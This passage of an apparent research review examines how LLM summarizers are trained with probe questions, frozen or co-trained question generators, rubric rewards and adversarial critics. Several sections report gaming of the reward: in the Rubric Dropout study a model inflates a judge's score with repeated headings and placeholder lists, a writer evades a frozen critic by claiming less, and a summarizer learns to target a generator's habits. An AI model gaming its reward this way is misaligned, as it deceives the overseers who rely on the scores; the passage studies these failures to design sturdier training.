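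Hardalov and colleagues raised accuracy without an adversarially trained question generator. They showed a larger model the document and prompted it for 20 questions at once, each about a different fact or detail. On ten cartridges, this raised accuracy from 55.9% to 62.7%. Choosing longer documents more often, in proportion to their length, raised it further to 64.7%, close to the 66.8% that the model reached with the full text in its prompt. The first step changed both the question-writing model and its prompt, so how much each contributed is unknown. Generating 20 questions together probably helps because the earlier questions are in the model's context when it writes the next one, unlike in five independent draws.

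This is good evidence for a frozen generator and weaker evidence for fresh questions. Hardalov and colleagues found the blind spot by counting, fixed it before training and recovered most of the lost accuracy. But they wrote their questions once and reused them on every pass, and a large, well-spread set was enough in this case. The method also needs something to count. Numbers in a financial table are easy to list, but nobody has a complete list of what a family doctor needs from a hospital record.

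### Scoring a random part of a rubric

A different experiment tests whether randomly varying what is scored during training makes a model less likely to exploit the score. It uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an LLM judge applies to answers to open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with rubric rewards on medical and scientific prompts. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on prompts from other collections, with different criteria, and had both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company mark the answers.

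Both scores rose at first. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with physician-written criteria, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The model was learning to raise the training judge's score without writing better answers, which is known as reward hacking. Late in training on science prompts, its answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

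The remedy was to drop a random share of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. The same remaining criteria apply to all 16 sampled answers to a prompt, since otherwise one answer could score higher than another just because its criteria were easier. The judge still marks the full list in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging.

Dropping criteria doesn't change what the trainer rewards on average. It changes how reliably the reward arrives. Let δ_k be an answer's mark on criterion k, 1 or 0, minus the average mark in its group, and let w_k be the criterion's weight. If the trainer drops each criterion with probability f, the answer's lead over its group has

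average = (1 − f) × Σ w_k δ_k

variance = f(1 − f) × Σ w_k² δ_k²

With f at 0.5 and all weights at 1, an answer that leads by 0.8 on a single criterion has an average lead of 0.4 and a variance of 0.16. An answer that leads by 0.2 on each of four criteria has the same average lead, but its variance is only 0.04. An answer that relies on one trick therefore gets a less steady reward than one that is slightly better all round. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method might work, not as an established mechanism.

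For their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600 were:

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none on the medical prompts, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Peak scores during training were similar with and without dropout, so the benefit came from a slower decline. Scores still fell steeply with dropout. On the science prompts, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

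The medical gains are also less certain than the table suggests, because Yang and colleagues ran most configurations only once. They ran 50% dropout twice with a 4-billion-parameter model on the medical prompts, and the runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout. A gain of one or two points could therefore easily be chance. The gains of six and seven points on the science prompts are less likely to be.

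Near-duplicates weakened the effect. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. Otherwise, at least one still rewards the same behavior. Dropping similar criteria as a group raised scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the largest gain came from the medical setting with the unstable repeat runs. A question generator has the same weakness, since the summarizer may need only one fact to answer a dozen newly worded questions about the home antibiotic.

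This result suggests that varying the score helps even without an opponent that looks for faults, which supports using a frozen generator. However, the method only samples criteria from an existing list, so the result provides little evidence about content the list never mentioned. The only budget on the answers was a length limit, which the science answers eventually reached, so dropout may have prevented some padding that a tighter limit would also have prevented.

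### Frozen rewards for text summarizers

Several projects reward text with a frozen scorer, but most of those that closely resemble probe questioning prepare their questions in advance. Jeong and colleagues wrote five questions per research paper before training began. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) uses five to ten multiple-choice questions per hospital discharge note, and rewards a chatbot, not a summarizer, for the share it answers correctly. Its guidelines ask for questions that matter to the patient and suggest categories such as medication after discharge. A short fixed list written to those guidelines might well cover the warfarin change, which five free draws would usually miss.

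Real records can also supply the questions. Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, trained a model to describe in words what a student knows, based on the student's past answers. A frozen model reads only the description and predicts whether the student will get particular questions right. The reward combines the accuracy of those predictions with a penalty for length. In one test with a simulated student, the trained model's summary correctly identified trouble with division, negative results and multiplying by 6, but it listed addition as a strength, although the student had been programmed to forget to carry. A summary can allow accurate predictions of most answers and still omit a weakness that a teacher would want to know about.

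*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) checks individual claims instead of asking questions. It rewards clinical summaries for being complete and supported by the source, and needs no human-written reference summaries. In a separate evaluation by GPT-5, the trained model's summaries had fewer omissions and fewer invented statements than the original model's. This suggests that training against a fixed kind of check can reduce omissions, at least as another LLM judges them.

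The nearest case to fresh probes is *SUMONE*, with its randomly hidden blocks. Random hiding has no preference for prose over tables, unlike the generator that Hardalov and colleagues examined. The results on its test of long-term memory were fairly even across different kinds of question:

| Kind of question | No training | Trained on an LLM judge's rating | Trained on rebuilding hidden blocks |
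|---|---|---|---|
| About one conversation | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Combining several conversations | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| About the order or timing of events | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| About facts that later changed | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

Training on the judge's rating produced a summarizer that was excellent on changed facts but very poor at combining conversations. The summarizer trained on hidden blocks avoided both extremes, as one would expect if random probes spread the reward across the whole source. However, it did worse than the untrained model on two of the four kinds.

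However, *SUMONE* doesn't test whether redrawing the probes matters. Its training ran for 600 steps with six histories per step, or 3,600 from a set of about 5,000, so the summarizer saw each history less than once on average. With so few repeats, a fixed choice of hidden blocks for each history would have worked in almost the same way. A direct test would train two summarizers on the same documents for many passes, one with a fixed list of questions and one with new questions from the same generator, and keep the number of questions per visit equal.

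Fresh questions also can't fix faulty marking. Listing many possible answers, as Zakazov and colleagues' compressor did, can work even on questions a model has never seen. A developer who switches to fresh questions still needs an answerer and a marking rule that give no credit for such lists.

### What fresh questions cost

Writing new questions adds less compute to training than the increase in the number of questions suggests. Suppose training visits each of 5,000 documents 20 times, with five questions per visit. A fixed list needs 25,000 questions, and fresh draws need 500,000. But if the trainer samples eight summaries per visit, the answerer has to produce 4 million answers under either plan. The generator's share of the compute is larger than these counts imply, because it reads the whole source while the answerer reads only a summary.

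Batching reduces that share. At 20 questions per call, 100 questions about a document take five calls instead of 100. Hardalov and colleagues estimate that their version cut the cost of producing training data by a factor of up to 20. They used 100 to 200 questions per document, each with one answer from the target model, and found that 10 to 20 passes were often enough to come within 5% of the best result. Training an original cartridge on a single collection of text took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. That can be worthwhile for a collection that many people will consult, but it would be a lot of computation for a note that one doctor reads once. A summarizer is trained once for all the documents it later condenses, and it needs no questions after training.

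Rebuilding hidden text takes more compute per summary than answering a few questions. In *SUMONE*, the frozen model may have to write thousands of tokens for each of the 48 summaries at a step, and a judge has to grade all of that text. Five short answers would take perhaps a hundred tokens. The training still fit on one machine with eight chips, partly because the summarizer has only 2 billion parameters.

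Most developers using a frozen generator could sensibly have a strong model write a large pool of questions for each document in batches, check the pool for gaps before training, and draw a new random handful each time training returns to the document. The pool gives nearly all the coverage of endless fresh questions, and people can inspect it. It still misses the facts that the generator never asks about, shown in the bottom row of the coverage table. A larger pool or more visits won't reveal these gaps, but a developer can add questions about any that an audit finds.

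## The case for training the generator against the summarizer

One reason to train the question generator is that a frozen one seldom produces questions about some facts. An audit before training can find some of these gaps, but the auditor has to know what to look for, and the summarizer's weak points change as it learns. A generator trained alongside the summarizer would in effect keep auditing, always on current summaries.

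A frozen generator also wastes more of its questions as training goes on, because the summarizer learns to answer most of them. A question that every sampled summary can answer adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't help the trainer tell better summaries from worse ones. In the earlier example, a question about the warfarin change came up on only about one visit in ten. If training the generator raised the share of questions about it from 2% to 40%, the chance of at least one such question per visit would rise to 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and a summarizer that still left out the change would lose points nearly every time.

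But training can only reward questions that the generator writes. If it never writes one about doses, it gets no reward that would lead it to start. The hope is that the generator generalizes, so that a reward for exposing a missing antibiotic dose also makes it more likely to write a question about a blood thinner.

### From every check to the worst check

The formal version of this idea comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic. Their method trains one model, the writer, to produce text and another, the critic, to find faults in it. They start from a demanding goal, which is text that passes every check that applies to it. Let R(c) be 1 if the text passes check c and 0 if it fails. Multiplying all the results gives 1 only if every check passes, and so does taking the smallest result:

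R(c₁) × R(c₂) × … × R(cₙ) = min R(c)

A trainer who could go straight to a check that the text fails wouldn't need to run the others. Finding that check is the hard part, because a long biography contains dozens of claims and a program can receive an endless variety of inputs. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the search with a critic that reads the text and proposes a check it will probably fail:

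max over writers, min over critics: average of R(text, check proposed by the critic)

With an ideal critic, the best writer for this game is also the best writer for the original goal. A real critic misses faults, so some bad text gets full marks, but its average score can also distinguish between flawed texts. Under the strict goal, a biography with one false claim among 30 scores 0, as does a biography with ten. An imperfect critic is more likely to catch a false claim in the biography with ten, so the better biography scores higher on average.

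This scheme handles errors better than omissions. A writer can pass every factual check by writing only what is true, but a summarizer with a tight length limit can't answer every possible question, so its worst check always fails, as in the equal-facts game. The objective therefore needs a fix, such as the importance weights described earlier or a rule that limits the generator to questions a good summary has room to answer.

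### How RLAC updates both models

In the biography experiments, the writer and critic start as copies of the same open-weight LLM from the Qwen3 family. Wu and colleagues used 120 biography subjects for training and 50 others for testing, and asked for exactly four or eight sentences on each. In every round, the writer produces ten biographies per person. The critic reads each one with its sentences numbered and proposes four errors. For each error, it gives a reason, the sentence number and the false claim in at most eight words. Its instructions include an example paragraph that says Albert Einstein was born in New York City. The correct response is to point to that sentence, because he was born in Ulm.

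A validator then checks the accusation in two steps. It first tests whether the numbered sentence makes the claim, since otherwise the critic could win by inventing a false statement and attributing it to the writer. It then uses FactScore, a tool that compares claims with Wikipedia, to determine whether the claim is true. If the sentence makes the claim and the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the writer 0. Otherwise, the scores are reversed.

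Both models learn through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. For the writer, a pair consists of two biographies of the same person, one that survived the critic and one that didn't:

loss = −log σ( β log [P(good) / P_ref(good)] − β log [P(bad) / P_ref(bad)] )

P is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, and P_ref is the probability that a frozen reference copy assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the pair counts. When the two copies agree, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as training makes the surviving biography more probable and the failed one less probable.

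Each of the critic's pairs consists of two accusations about the same biography, one that the validator confirmed and one that it rejected. The critic isn't rewarded for variety, so it could keep winning with a single kind of fault. If all ten biographies of a person pass, or all ten fail, the writer has no pair to learn from. A summarizer with a tight budget would often have this problem.

For eight-sentence biographies from the 8-billion-parameter model, the results per biography were:

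| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
| Fixed reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
| Checking every fact (FactTune-FS) | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| *RLAC* | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The clearest result is the reduction in validator calls. With ten biographies for each of 120 people, four accusations per biography take 4,800 calls per round, regardless of biography length, whereas exhaustive checking takes more calls with every extra fact. The reduction was 4.4-fold with four-sentence biographies and 5.7-fold here. These figures exclude the computation used to run and train the critic.

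The gain in accuracy is less clear. Biographies from the adversarial method had about 0.8 fewer incorrect facts each than those from exhaustive checking, but also about 0.8 fewer correct ones. A reader who wanted the most true information might prefer exhaustive checking. The share of correct facts also dipped early in training, from 0.653 to 0.641, because the critic was still proposing trivial or mistaken errors. A co-trained question generator would probably need a similar warm-up before its questions were worth training on.

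### What happens when the critic stops learning

Wu and colleagues also trained a writer against a frozen critic, which read every new biography but kept the same weights. In their runs with the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts was slightly higher with the frozen critic (0.825) than with the trained one (0.817), but that writer achieved this by claiming less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, down from 19.6 before training, while the average rose to 21.6 for the writer with the trained critic.

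The validator's verdicts show that the frozen critic became less effective during training. By the end, about 81% of the claims it accused were true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. A shortage of errors to find doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the two writers ended with nearly the same share of false claims in their test biographies, about 18%. The frozen critic, right 19% of the time, was therefore doing little better than picking claims at random, while the trained critic was right about 40% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the accusations concern training biographies and the error rates come from test biographies. It is still good evidence that a writer can learn to evade a critic with fixed habits while continuing to make many errors.

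Only part of this carries over to omissions. A summarizer can escape a critic that looks for errors by saying less, because an empty biography contains no errors. But saying less makes it fail more questions, so it would have to get around a frozen question generator some other way, such as by focusing on the topics the generator asks about most. The frozen critic's falling hit rate is more relevant, since a question generator with fixed habits could become less effective in the same way.

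The same thing happened with computer programs, where the critic proposes an input that should make the code fail. The validator runs the writer's program and a reference solution on that input, and counts a fault if the outputs differ or the writer's program crashes. Over three rounds, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real fault fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, and its tests became minor variations on earlier ones, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

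The effect on the programs was small. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the model solved 91.5% before training, 92.1% after training with the frozen critic and 93.3% after training with the trained one. The difference between the two critics was two problems. Across nine benchmark scores, Wu and colleagues' method averaged 56.6, and a method that runs every available test averaged 55.9. Their method ran 192,000 tests in training instead of 7.86 million, but much of that reduction came from using 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. It ran roughly a quarter as many tests per problem.

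In another control, Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts on biographies with random ones. The share of correct facts ended at 0.607, slightly below the 0.619 before training. Training the writer against the critic therefore didn't help by itself, and the improvement depended on a sound validator. A validator with a consistent bias, such as treating any question about a number as important, could do more harm than a random one, because both models could learn the bias.

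### Adapting without trying to win

A critic can adapt as a writer improves without opposing it. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to give useful advice. The critic commented on a draft, the writer revised it, and an LLM judge scored whether the comment identified a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it and whether that part of the text improved. In one version, the critic trained once on the writer's original drafts. In the other, the critic and writer took turns training over three rounds, with the same total amount of training data.

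One of the tests comes close to measuring omissions, because it counts how many key points from a reference list a research report covers. Coverage was 71.9% before training, 75.2% with the critic that trained once and 76.1% with the critic that kept adapting. On a writing benchmark, the scores were 72.3, 76.0 and 76.7. Training the critic once produced most of the gain, and continued adaptation added about a point. Human readers saw a larger difference on the writing tasks. In a blind comparison over 50 prompts, three students preferred the text from the version with the adapting critic on 36 and the text from the version with the critic trained once on 5, with 8 ties.

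Kim and colleagues also tested whether a model's faults are specific to that model. They trained three critics on drafts by different models, then used each critic to train the same writer. The critic trained on the writer's own drafts raised the writer's benchmark score by 3.6 points, while one trained on drafts by a much smaller model raised it by 2.3. Much of a critic's skill therefore transfers between writers, but some is specific to the writer whose drafts it trained on. This supports training a question generator on the current summarizer's output, though it doesn't show that the two must be trained against each other.

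*INFUSER* (2026) reports a similar advantage in mathematics and programming. Its question generator reads textbook passages and writes problems for another model, the solver, to train on. An 8-billion-parameter generator trained alongside the solver gave significantly better results than a frozen one with 32 billion. The trained generator's reward was a score for each problem's influence on the solver's learning, so the reward didn't favor problems that the solver couldn't do.

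### What a validator for omissions has to check

A validator can check a claimed error by looking up the sentence it points to, but an omission leaves no such sentence. When the generator claims that the summary lacks something from the source that it should include, the validator has to confirm that the source answers the question, that the summary doesn't, and that the answer matters to the reader. The earlier hospital summary can serve as an example: "Admitted with pneumonia. Rash on amoxicillin; discharged on doxycycline."

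| Probe question | Does the record answer it? | Does the summary lack the answer? | Does her family doctor need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is her new daily dose of warfarin? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which drug gave her a rash? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What was her blood pressure? | No | Yes | Possibly |
| How old is she? | Yes | Yes | No, the doctor has it on file |

Only the warfarin question should earn the generator a reward. To check a question against the source, an answerer can read the full record and try to reach the generator's answer. This removes questions the record doesn't answer and questions whose supplied answer is wrong.

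The answerer reads only the summary, and if it can't answer the question, the validator confirms an omission. But answerers sometimes fail even when the summary contains the information, as Deutsch and colleagues found with their metric. A developer could reduce such mistakes by using several answerers and confirming an omission only when all of them fail. Lucky guesses can also hide real omissions, but the "insufficient information" option that Jeong and colleagues used prevents most of these guesses. With no summary, their answerer declined 91.9% of the questions and got only 2.6% right.

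The developer should also test the validator before training. One way is to adapt a method that Jeong and colleagues used to calibrate their scoring model. They rewrote good summaries of research papers as fluent but vague overviews, leaving out the technical mechanisms, equations and numerical results. A working validator should confirm many more omissions in the vague overviews than in the original summaries. If it doesn't, a generator trained against it will learn from noise.

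Importance is the hardest of the three to check, because no reference like Wikipedia lists what a reader needs. It also depends on the budget, since when a summary is full, a missing fact is a fault only if it matters more than something the summary includes. The validator could require the generator to name a passage that the summarizer should have cut to make room. For the warfarin dose, that would be easy if the summary also gave the patient's age, and much harder if every word were essential.

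The scoring rule for bad questions would also need to change. In *RLAC*, an accusation that the validator rejects counts as a win for the writer. For summaries, it would be safer to discard an unfair question without crediting the summarizer, since the generator's mistake is not evidence about the summary.

### Using questions to repair notes and summaries

Some systems use questions to find and fix omissions without changing any model's weights. *Enhancing Conversational Agents via Task-Oriented Adversarial Memory Adaptation* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the notes a chatbot keeps about long conversations. One LLM writes question-and-answer pairs about each session. A second tries to answer the questions from the notes and, when it fails, describes what went wrong. A third then adds the missing information and revises the instructions for taking later notes.

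In one of their examples, a man called Jon says he has been rehearsing hard and working on business plans, and that it has been stressful. The notes recorded that he wouldn't quit but not what he was working on. The system failed a question about this work, so it added a sentence about the rehearsals and plans and instructed the note-taker to include more detail and context in future.

The repairs helped much more on some questions than on others. When Deng and colleagues asked further questions about each conversation, the share answered correctly rose from 28.4% to 65% in one case and from 33.3% to 85% in another. The gains were small on the questions that come with LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations. With GPT-4o-mini, the average overlap with the correct answers rose from 49.9 to 52.4 for one note-taking system and from 46.9 to 47.2 for another. For the second system, using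 ten questions per session instead of one made almost no difference. The further questions were probably more similar to those used for the repairs than the benchmark's questions were, which would explain much of the gap.

This system is closer to a frozen generator that writes fresh questions, despite the word "adversarial" in its name. The model that writes the questions reads the conversation but not the notes, so it can't look for weak points in the notes. Repairs also add text to the notes without removing any, whereas a summarizer with a fixed length limit would have to cut something.

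SummQ, a system by Wang and colleagues, summarizes long documents and adapts its quiz questions to the summary. Reviewers criticize both the summary and the 30-question quiz, and an examinee takes the quiz using only the summary. The larger version uses three agents for each writing and reviewing role. The writers merge their drafts, then vote on whether to use the merged version or the best single draft. If two reviewers raise the same problem, it stands. If only one does, the reviewers debate it and vote. The process repeats for up to three rounds, stopping earlier if nobody has complaints.

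To find out what the quiz contributed, Wang and colleagues removed the quiz writers, the quiz reviewers and the examinee. The table gives the summaries' single-word overlap with human summaries of film scripts:

| Agents in each role | With quiz | Without quiz |
|---|---|---|
| One | 39.3 | 34.3 |
| Three | 41.6 | 39.5 |

The quiz helped in both versions, but three agents per role without a quiz did as well as one agent per role with it, so extra drafts and reviews can apparently provide much of the same benefit. Removing the questions also removed a good deal of criticism, so the experiment can't show that quizzing is better than an equal amount of ordinary reviewing.

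Word overlap rose from 38.1 after one round to 40.6 after two and 41.6 after three, then stayed level through the fourth and fifth. The quizzes also became broader. Wang and colleagues divided each script into five equal parts and matched the questions to them. The first quizzes concentrated on the beginning and end, but by the third round more questions came from the middle. Supporters of a co-trained generator hope for this kind of shift, and here written feedback alone produced it.

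Human readers preferred the summaries too, though partly because of their length. Five doctoral students compared summaries of 20 recent papers on language technology and chose the quiz system's summaries 88% of the time over those of GPT-4o and 82% of the time over those of o3, another OpenAI model. When Wang and colleagues shortened their system's summaries, the figures fell to 65% and 60%. With five students and 20 papers, there were at most 100 comparisons per model, so 60% could almost be chance.

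In this system, the summary reviewers read the quiz while they correct the summary, and the summary writers learn which questions the examinee failed. They are therefore working toward known questions, and Yao and colleagues found that summaries became less useful for other questions under that condition. The gains in word overlap and human preference suggest that the damage was limited here, perhaps because 30 questions cover a lot of material and the summaries had no tight length limit. The quiz writers also see the examinee's failures, so the agents could resolve a failed question by changing the question instead of the summary. The system has no validator independent of the summary and quiz agents to prevent this.

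### Tying a moving test to human criteria

When the test and the model taking it can both change, something has to keep them from drifting away from what people want. Two projects that train models on open-ended questions use rubrics (the lists of grading criteria described earlier) for this, though neither trains a summarizer.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to answer medical questions and a second to write rubrics for grading the answers, updating both at every step. For each question, the first model writes four answers and the second writes four rubrics of about ten criteria each. An LLM judge marks every answer against every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average mark. The rubric generator's only input is the medical question, so it learns the answering model's weaknesses through its reward.

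That reward has four equal parts. It is higher when the generated rubric produces a wide spread of marks among the four answers, when its criteria differ from one another, and when it resembles a rubric that physicians wrote for the same question. It is also higher when the answering model uses the generated rubric to revise an answer and the revision scores better on the physicians' rubric. Rewarding a spread of marks avoids a problem with the worst-check objective. A criterion that every answer fails adds nothing to the spread, so the generator isn't rewarded for impossible demands. A question generator could be rewarded in the same way, for asking questions that some of the sampled summaries answer and others don't.

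The physicians' rubrics serve as the anchor. Ding and colleagues tested its value by training another version that used no physician rubrics at all. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.8% | 45.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed physician rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| Trained generator, no anchor | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
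| Trained generator, with anchor | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |

HealthBench-Hard comes from the same collection as the training questions. RaR-Medicine is another set of medical questions, with rubrics written by LLMs, and FollowBench tests whether a model follows several instructions at once. With the anchor, the model improved on all three tests. Without it, the trained generator still produced most of the gain on HealthBench-Hard, but the model got worse on the other two. A developer who tested only on questions like those used in training would have missed most of this difference.

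When Ding and colleagues froze the rubric generator, the result on HealthBench-Hard was better than with fixed physician rubrics but worse than with the trained generator. This fits the claim that training the generator helps beyond providing fresh criteria, although each configuration ran only once. Perhaps surprisingly, a small model's own rubrics were also better for training than the physicians' rubrics. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the lead over fixed physician rubrics was smaller (42.3% against 38.3%), and training took 78% longer.

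*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric during training but never trains the model that writes it. The 8-billion-parameter system being trained searches the web and writes long research reports. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results on each question and writes an initial set of criteria, which apply throughout training. At every training step, it reads several of the system's latest reports and the existing criteria, then adds criteria for strengths and faults not yet covered. For example, a new criterion could penalize reports that copied retrieved text word for word to make their citations look accurate. The trainer drops any added criterion on which all reports score the same, and keeps a limited number of those with the widest spread of scores.

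The permanent criteria tie the rubric to outside documents and keep old requirements in force while newer ones are added and removed. People didn't help write most of the training criteria, but they wrote or checked the criteria used in all four main benchmarks. Shao and colleagues found that adding new criteria during training raised the average score on three of these benchmarks by up to 2 points over using the initial criteria alone, and the gap widened as training continued. Training also worked without GPT-4.1. When Qwen3-8B, the model the system started from, wrote the criteria and judged the reports, the four-benchmark average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the OpenAI models and 53.9 before this stage of training.

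This result weakens the case for updating the generator's weights, because a frozen model kept finding useful new criteria. The frozen critic in *RLAC* also read the latest outputs but went stale, possibly because it was given one biography at a time, without its earlier accusations. GPT-4.1 could compare several reports and see the existing criteria. A developer could likewise show a frozen question generator several current summaries and its previous questions. Shao and colleagues didn't train their rubric writer for comparison, so it isn't clear how much training it would have helped.

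The rubric writer's access to information mattered about as much as whether the rubric changed. In Shao and colleagues' shorter runs with fixed criteria, scores averaged 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 when an LLM wrote criteria for each question from memory, and 56.7 when it could consult search results first. A question generator for summaries reads the full source, which is equivalent to having those search results. It still lacks information about the reader, such as that they are a family doctor who will soon renew the patient's warfarin prescription.

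## The case that a summarizer can still anticipate the questions

Sceptics point out that a summarizer can prepare for questions without seeing them in advance. A frozen generator can write a new question every time and still ask about diagnoses far more often than about allergies. The summarizer reads the same document as the generator, so over thousands of rewards it can learn which facts are likely to come up. Under a tight length limit, training then favours summaries that leave out the rest.

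### Why new questions leave the best summary unchanged

Suppose that each probe question concerns one fact, and that the answerer gets it right exactly when the summary contains that fact. Let p_i be the probability that the generator's next question is about fact i, and c_i the number of tokens it takes to state the fact. With a budget of B tokens, the best summary is the set of facts that gives

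the largest Σ p_i, subject to Σ c_i ≤ B

where both sums run over the facts in the summary. Asking five questions instead of one doesn't change the answer, because the average score is the same. Drawing new questions at every step doesn't change it either, since every draw uses the same probabilities. More draws only make the score less noisy, which helps the summarizer find this same summary sooner.

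This is the knapsack problem. Taking facts in order of p_i / c_i, their probability per token, usually gives a good answer. It can fail because a summary can't include part of a fact. With a budget of 50 tokens, a 10-token fact with a probability of 0.3 ranks above a 50-token fact with a probability of 0.5. Choosing the shorter fact first leaves no room for the longer one, which would have scored more. When all facts are the same length, taking the most probable ones is optimal.

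Take an invented record of a hip operation with five facts of equal length, and a summary with room for three. The last column shows what a family doctor would want to know:

| Fact | Share of the generator's questions | Share of the doctor's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Broken hip | 40% | 20% |
| Type of operation | 30% | 10% |
| New blood thinner | 20% | 25% |
| Follow-up date | 8% | 15% |
| Penicillin allergy | 2% | 30% |

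A summary of the first three facts scores 0.90 with the generator, and no summary that includes the allergy scores more than 0.72. In 20 visits with five new questions each, the allergy comes up about twice on average and the blood thinner about 20 times. The allergy would belong in the summary only if an answer about it counted more than ten times as much as one about the blood thinner.

The best summary for the doctor contains the allergy, the blood thinner and the broken hip. It scores 0.75 on the doctor's questions and 0.62 on the generator's. If a summarizer started there and trained to the optimum, its score on the generator's questions would rise to 0.90 and its score on the doctor's would fall to 0.55. A fixed list of questions would sometimes happen to include the allergy and reward the summarizer for keeping it, but with fresh questions that luck averages out.

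### How regular the habits are

The derivation assumes that the generator's preferences are regular enough to learn. Language models have stable preferences about content, at least when they write summaries. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize clinical-trial abstracts, sections of scientific papers and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words. It compiled 10 to 21 typical questions for each kind of text and measured how much of each answer remained as the summaries got shorter. When a model repeated the task, its ranking of the questions hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.98 between runs.

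Models from different companies often agreed about as well as models from the same family did. If question generators share preferences in the same way, switching to another company's generator would remove only some of the habits a summarizer learned. The study didn't test this, since its models chose what to keep rather than what to ask.

The models' choices matched experts' priorities poorly. When 18 experts rated the importance of each question, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.24 with what the models kept, compared with 0.22 for summaries made of randomly chosen text. All three physicians rated a question about a trial's significant statistical results 5 out of 5, but the example model's summaries covered it at a level equivalent to 2.5. The experts didn't always agree with each other either. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.60 for meeting transcripts but only 0.16 for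 astrophysics papers, so some documents have no single correct order of importance.

A developer can't reliably discover these habits by asking the model about them. Models' importance ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with what they kept in their summaries, so it is safer to sample a few hundred questions from a generator and count the topics. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with those of the experts, compared with 0.25 for its summaries, so a strong model may still be able to correct the generator's habits by weighting its questions by importance.

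### Text kept for one question and used for another

In the derivation, when a question is unlike those the generator usually produces, a summary helps only if it happens to contain the answer. The compaction study by Yao and colleagues, published in October 2026, provides a check on this. Its paragraphs, described earlier, came from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per paragraph. Keeping the sentences that a model judged necessary for one known question raised accuracy on that question by 11.4 points over random deletion.

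On the other questions, which were hidden during the selection, the difference was −0.4 points (95% interval −1.5 to 0.6), so the study detected no gain or loss.

That average combines two opposite effects. Yao and colleagues kept a quarter of the sentences and split the hidden questions by where their answers lay. Questions that shared evidence with the known question gained 4.3 points, and questions with separate evidence lost 2.9. The selected text contained only 18% of the evidence needed for the second group, less than the 25% expected by chance. The loss is small and not entirely stable. It shrank to 1.2 points, too small to detect, when the researchers repeated the test with a different known question, although it stayed at 3.3 with a smaller model.

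Missing evidence seems to be the cause. The model answered some questions correctly with the full paragraph but incorrectly once part of the evidence was deleted. Restoring some of the deleted evidence corrected 46% of these answers, while adding the same number of irrelevant sentences corrected 20%.

Results on other material point the other way. This table shows the difference from random deletion, in percentage points, when the texts kept a quarter of their sentences:

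| Material | All hidden questions | Hidden questions with separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC paragraphs | −0.8 | −2.9 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | +17.2 | +0.2 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical-trial reports) | +12.5 | +9.8 |

On FEVER, about half of the hidden claims shared evidence with the known one, and those claims account for the gain. The gain may not come from the text, because a model can judge a famous claim correctly from memory. When Yao and colleagues scored answers by what the remaining text supported, selection scored 1.0 points lower than random deletion, which was not a detectable difference.

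The trial reports are a clearer exception. The researchers had predicted that claims with separate evidence wouldn't gain, but the selected text contained 46% of the evidence for those claims, compared with 25% under random deletion. Sentences that matter for one result of a trial apparently tend to matter for others.

Selection also helped on recorded customer-service conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents. The known question was which identifier, such as an order number or product code, the agent would need for its next action, and the hidden questions were the same but about later actions. On the hidden questions, selection beat random deletion by 22.3 points at a quarter of the tokens. The comparison was inconclusive on long personal conversations. A model with no record of the conversation chose the right option 81.4% of the time, which left little room for a difference.

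Across the three sets of documents, Yao and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of evidence kept was associated with a gain of about 0.37 points on hidden questions. A summarizer that targets its question generator should therefore do less harm when a few passages answer most questions than when each question depends on a different passage.

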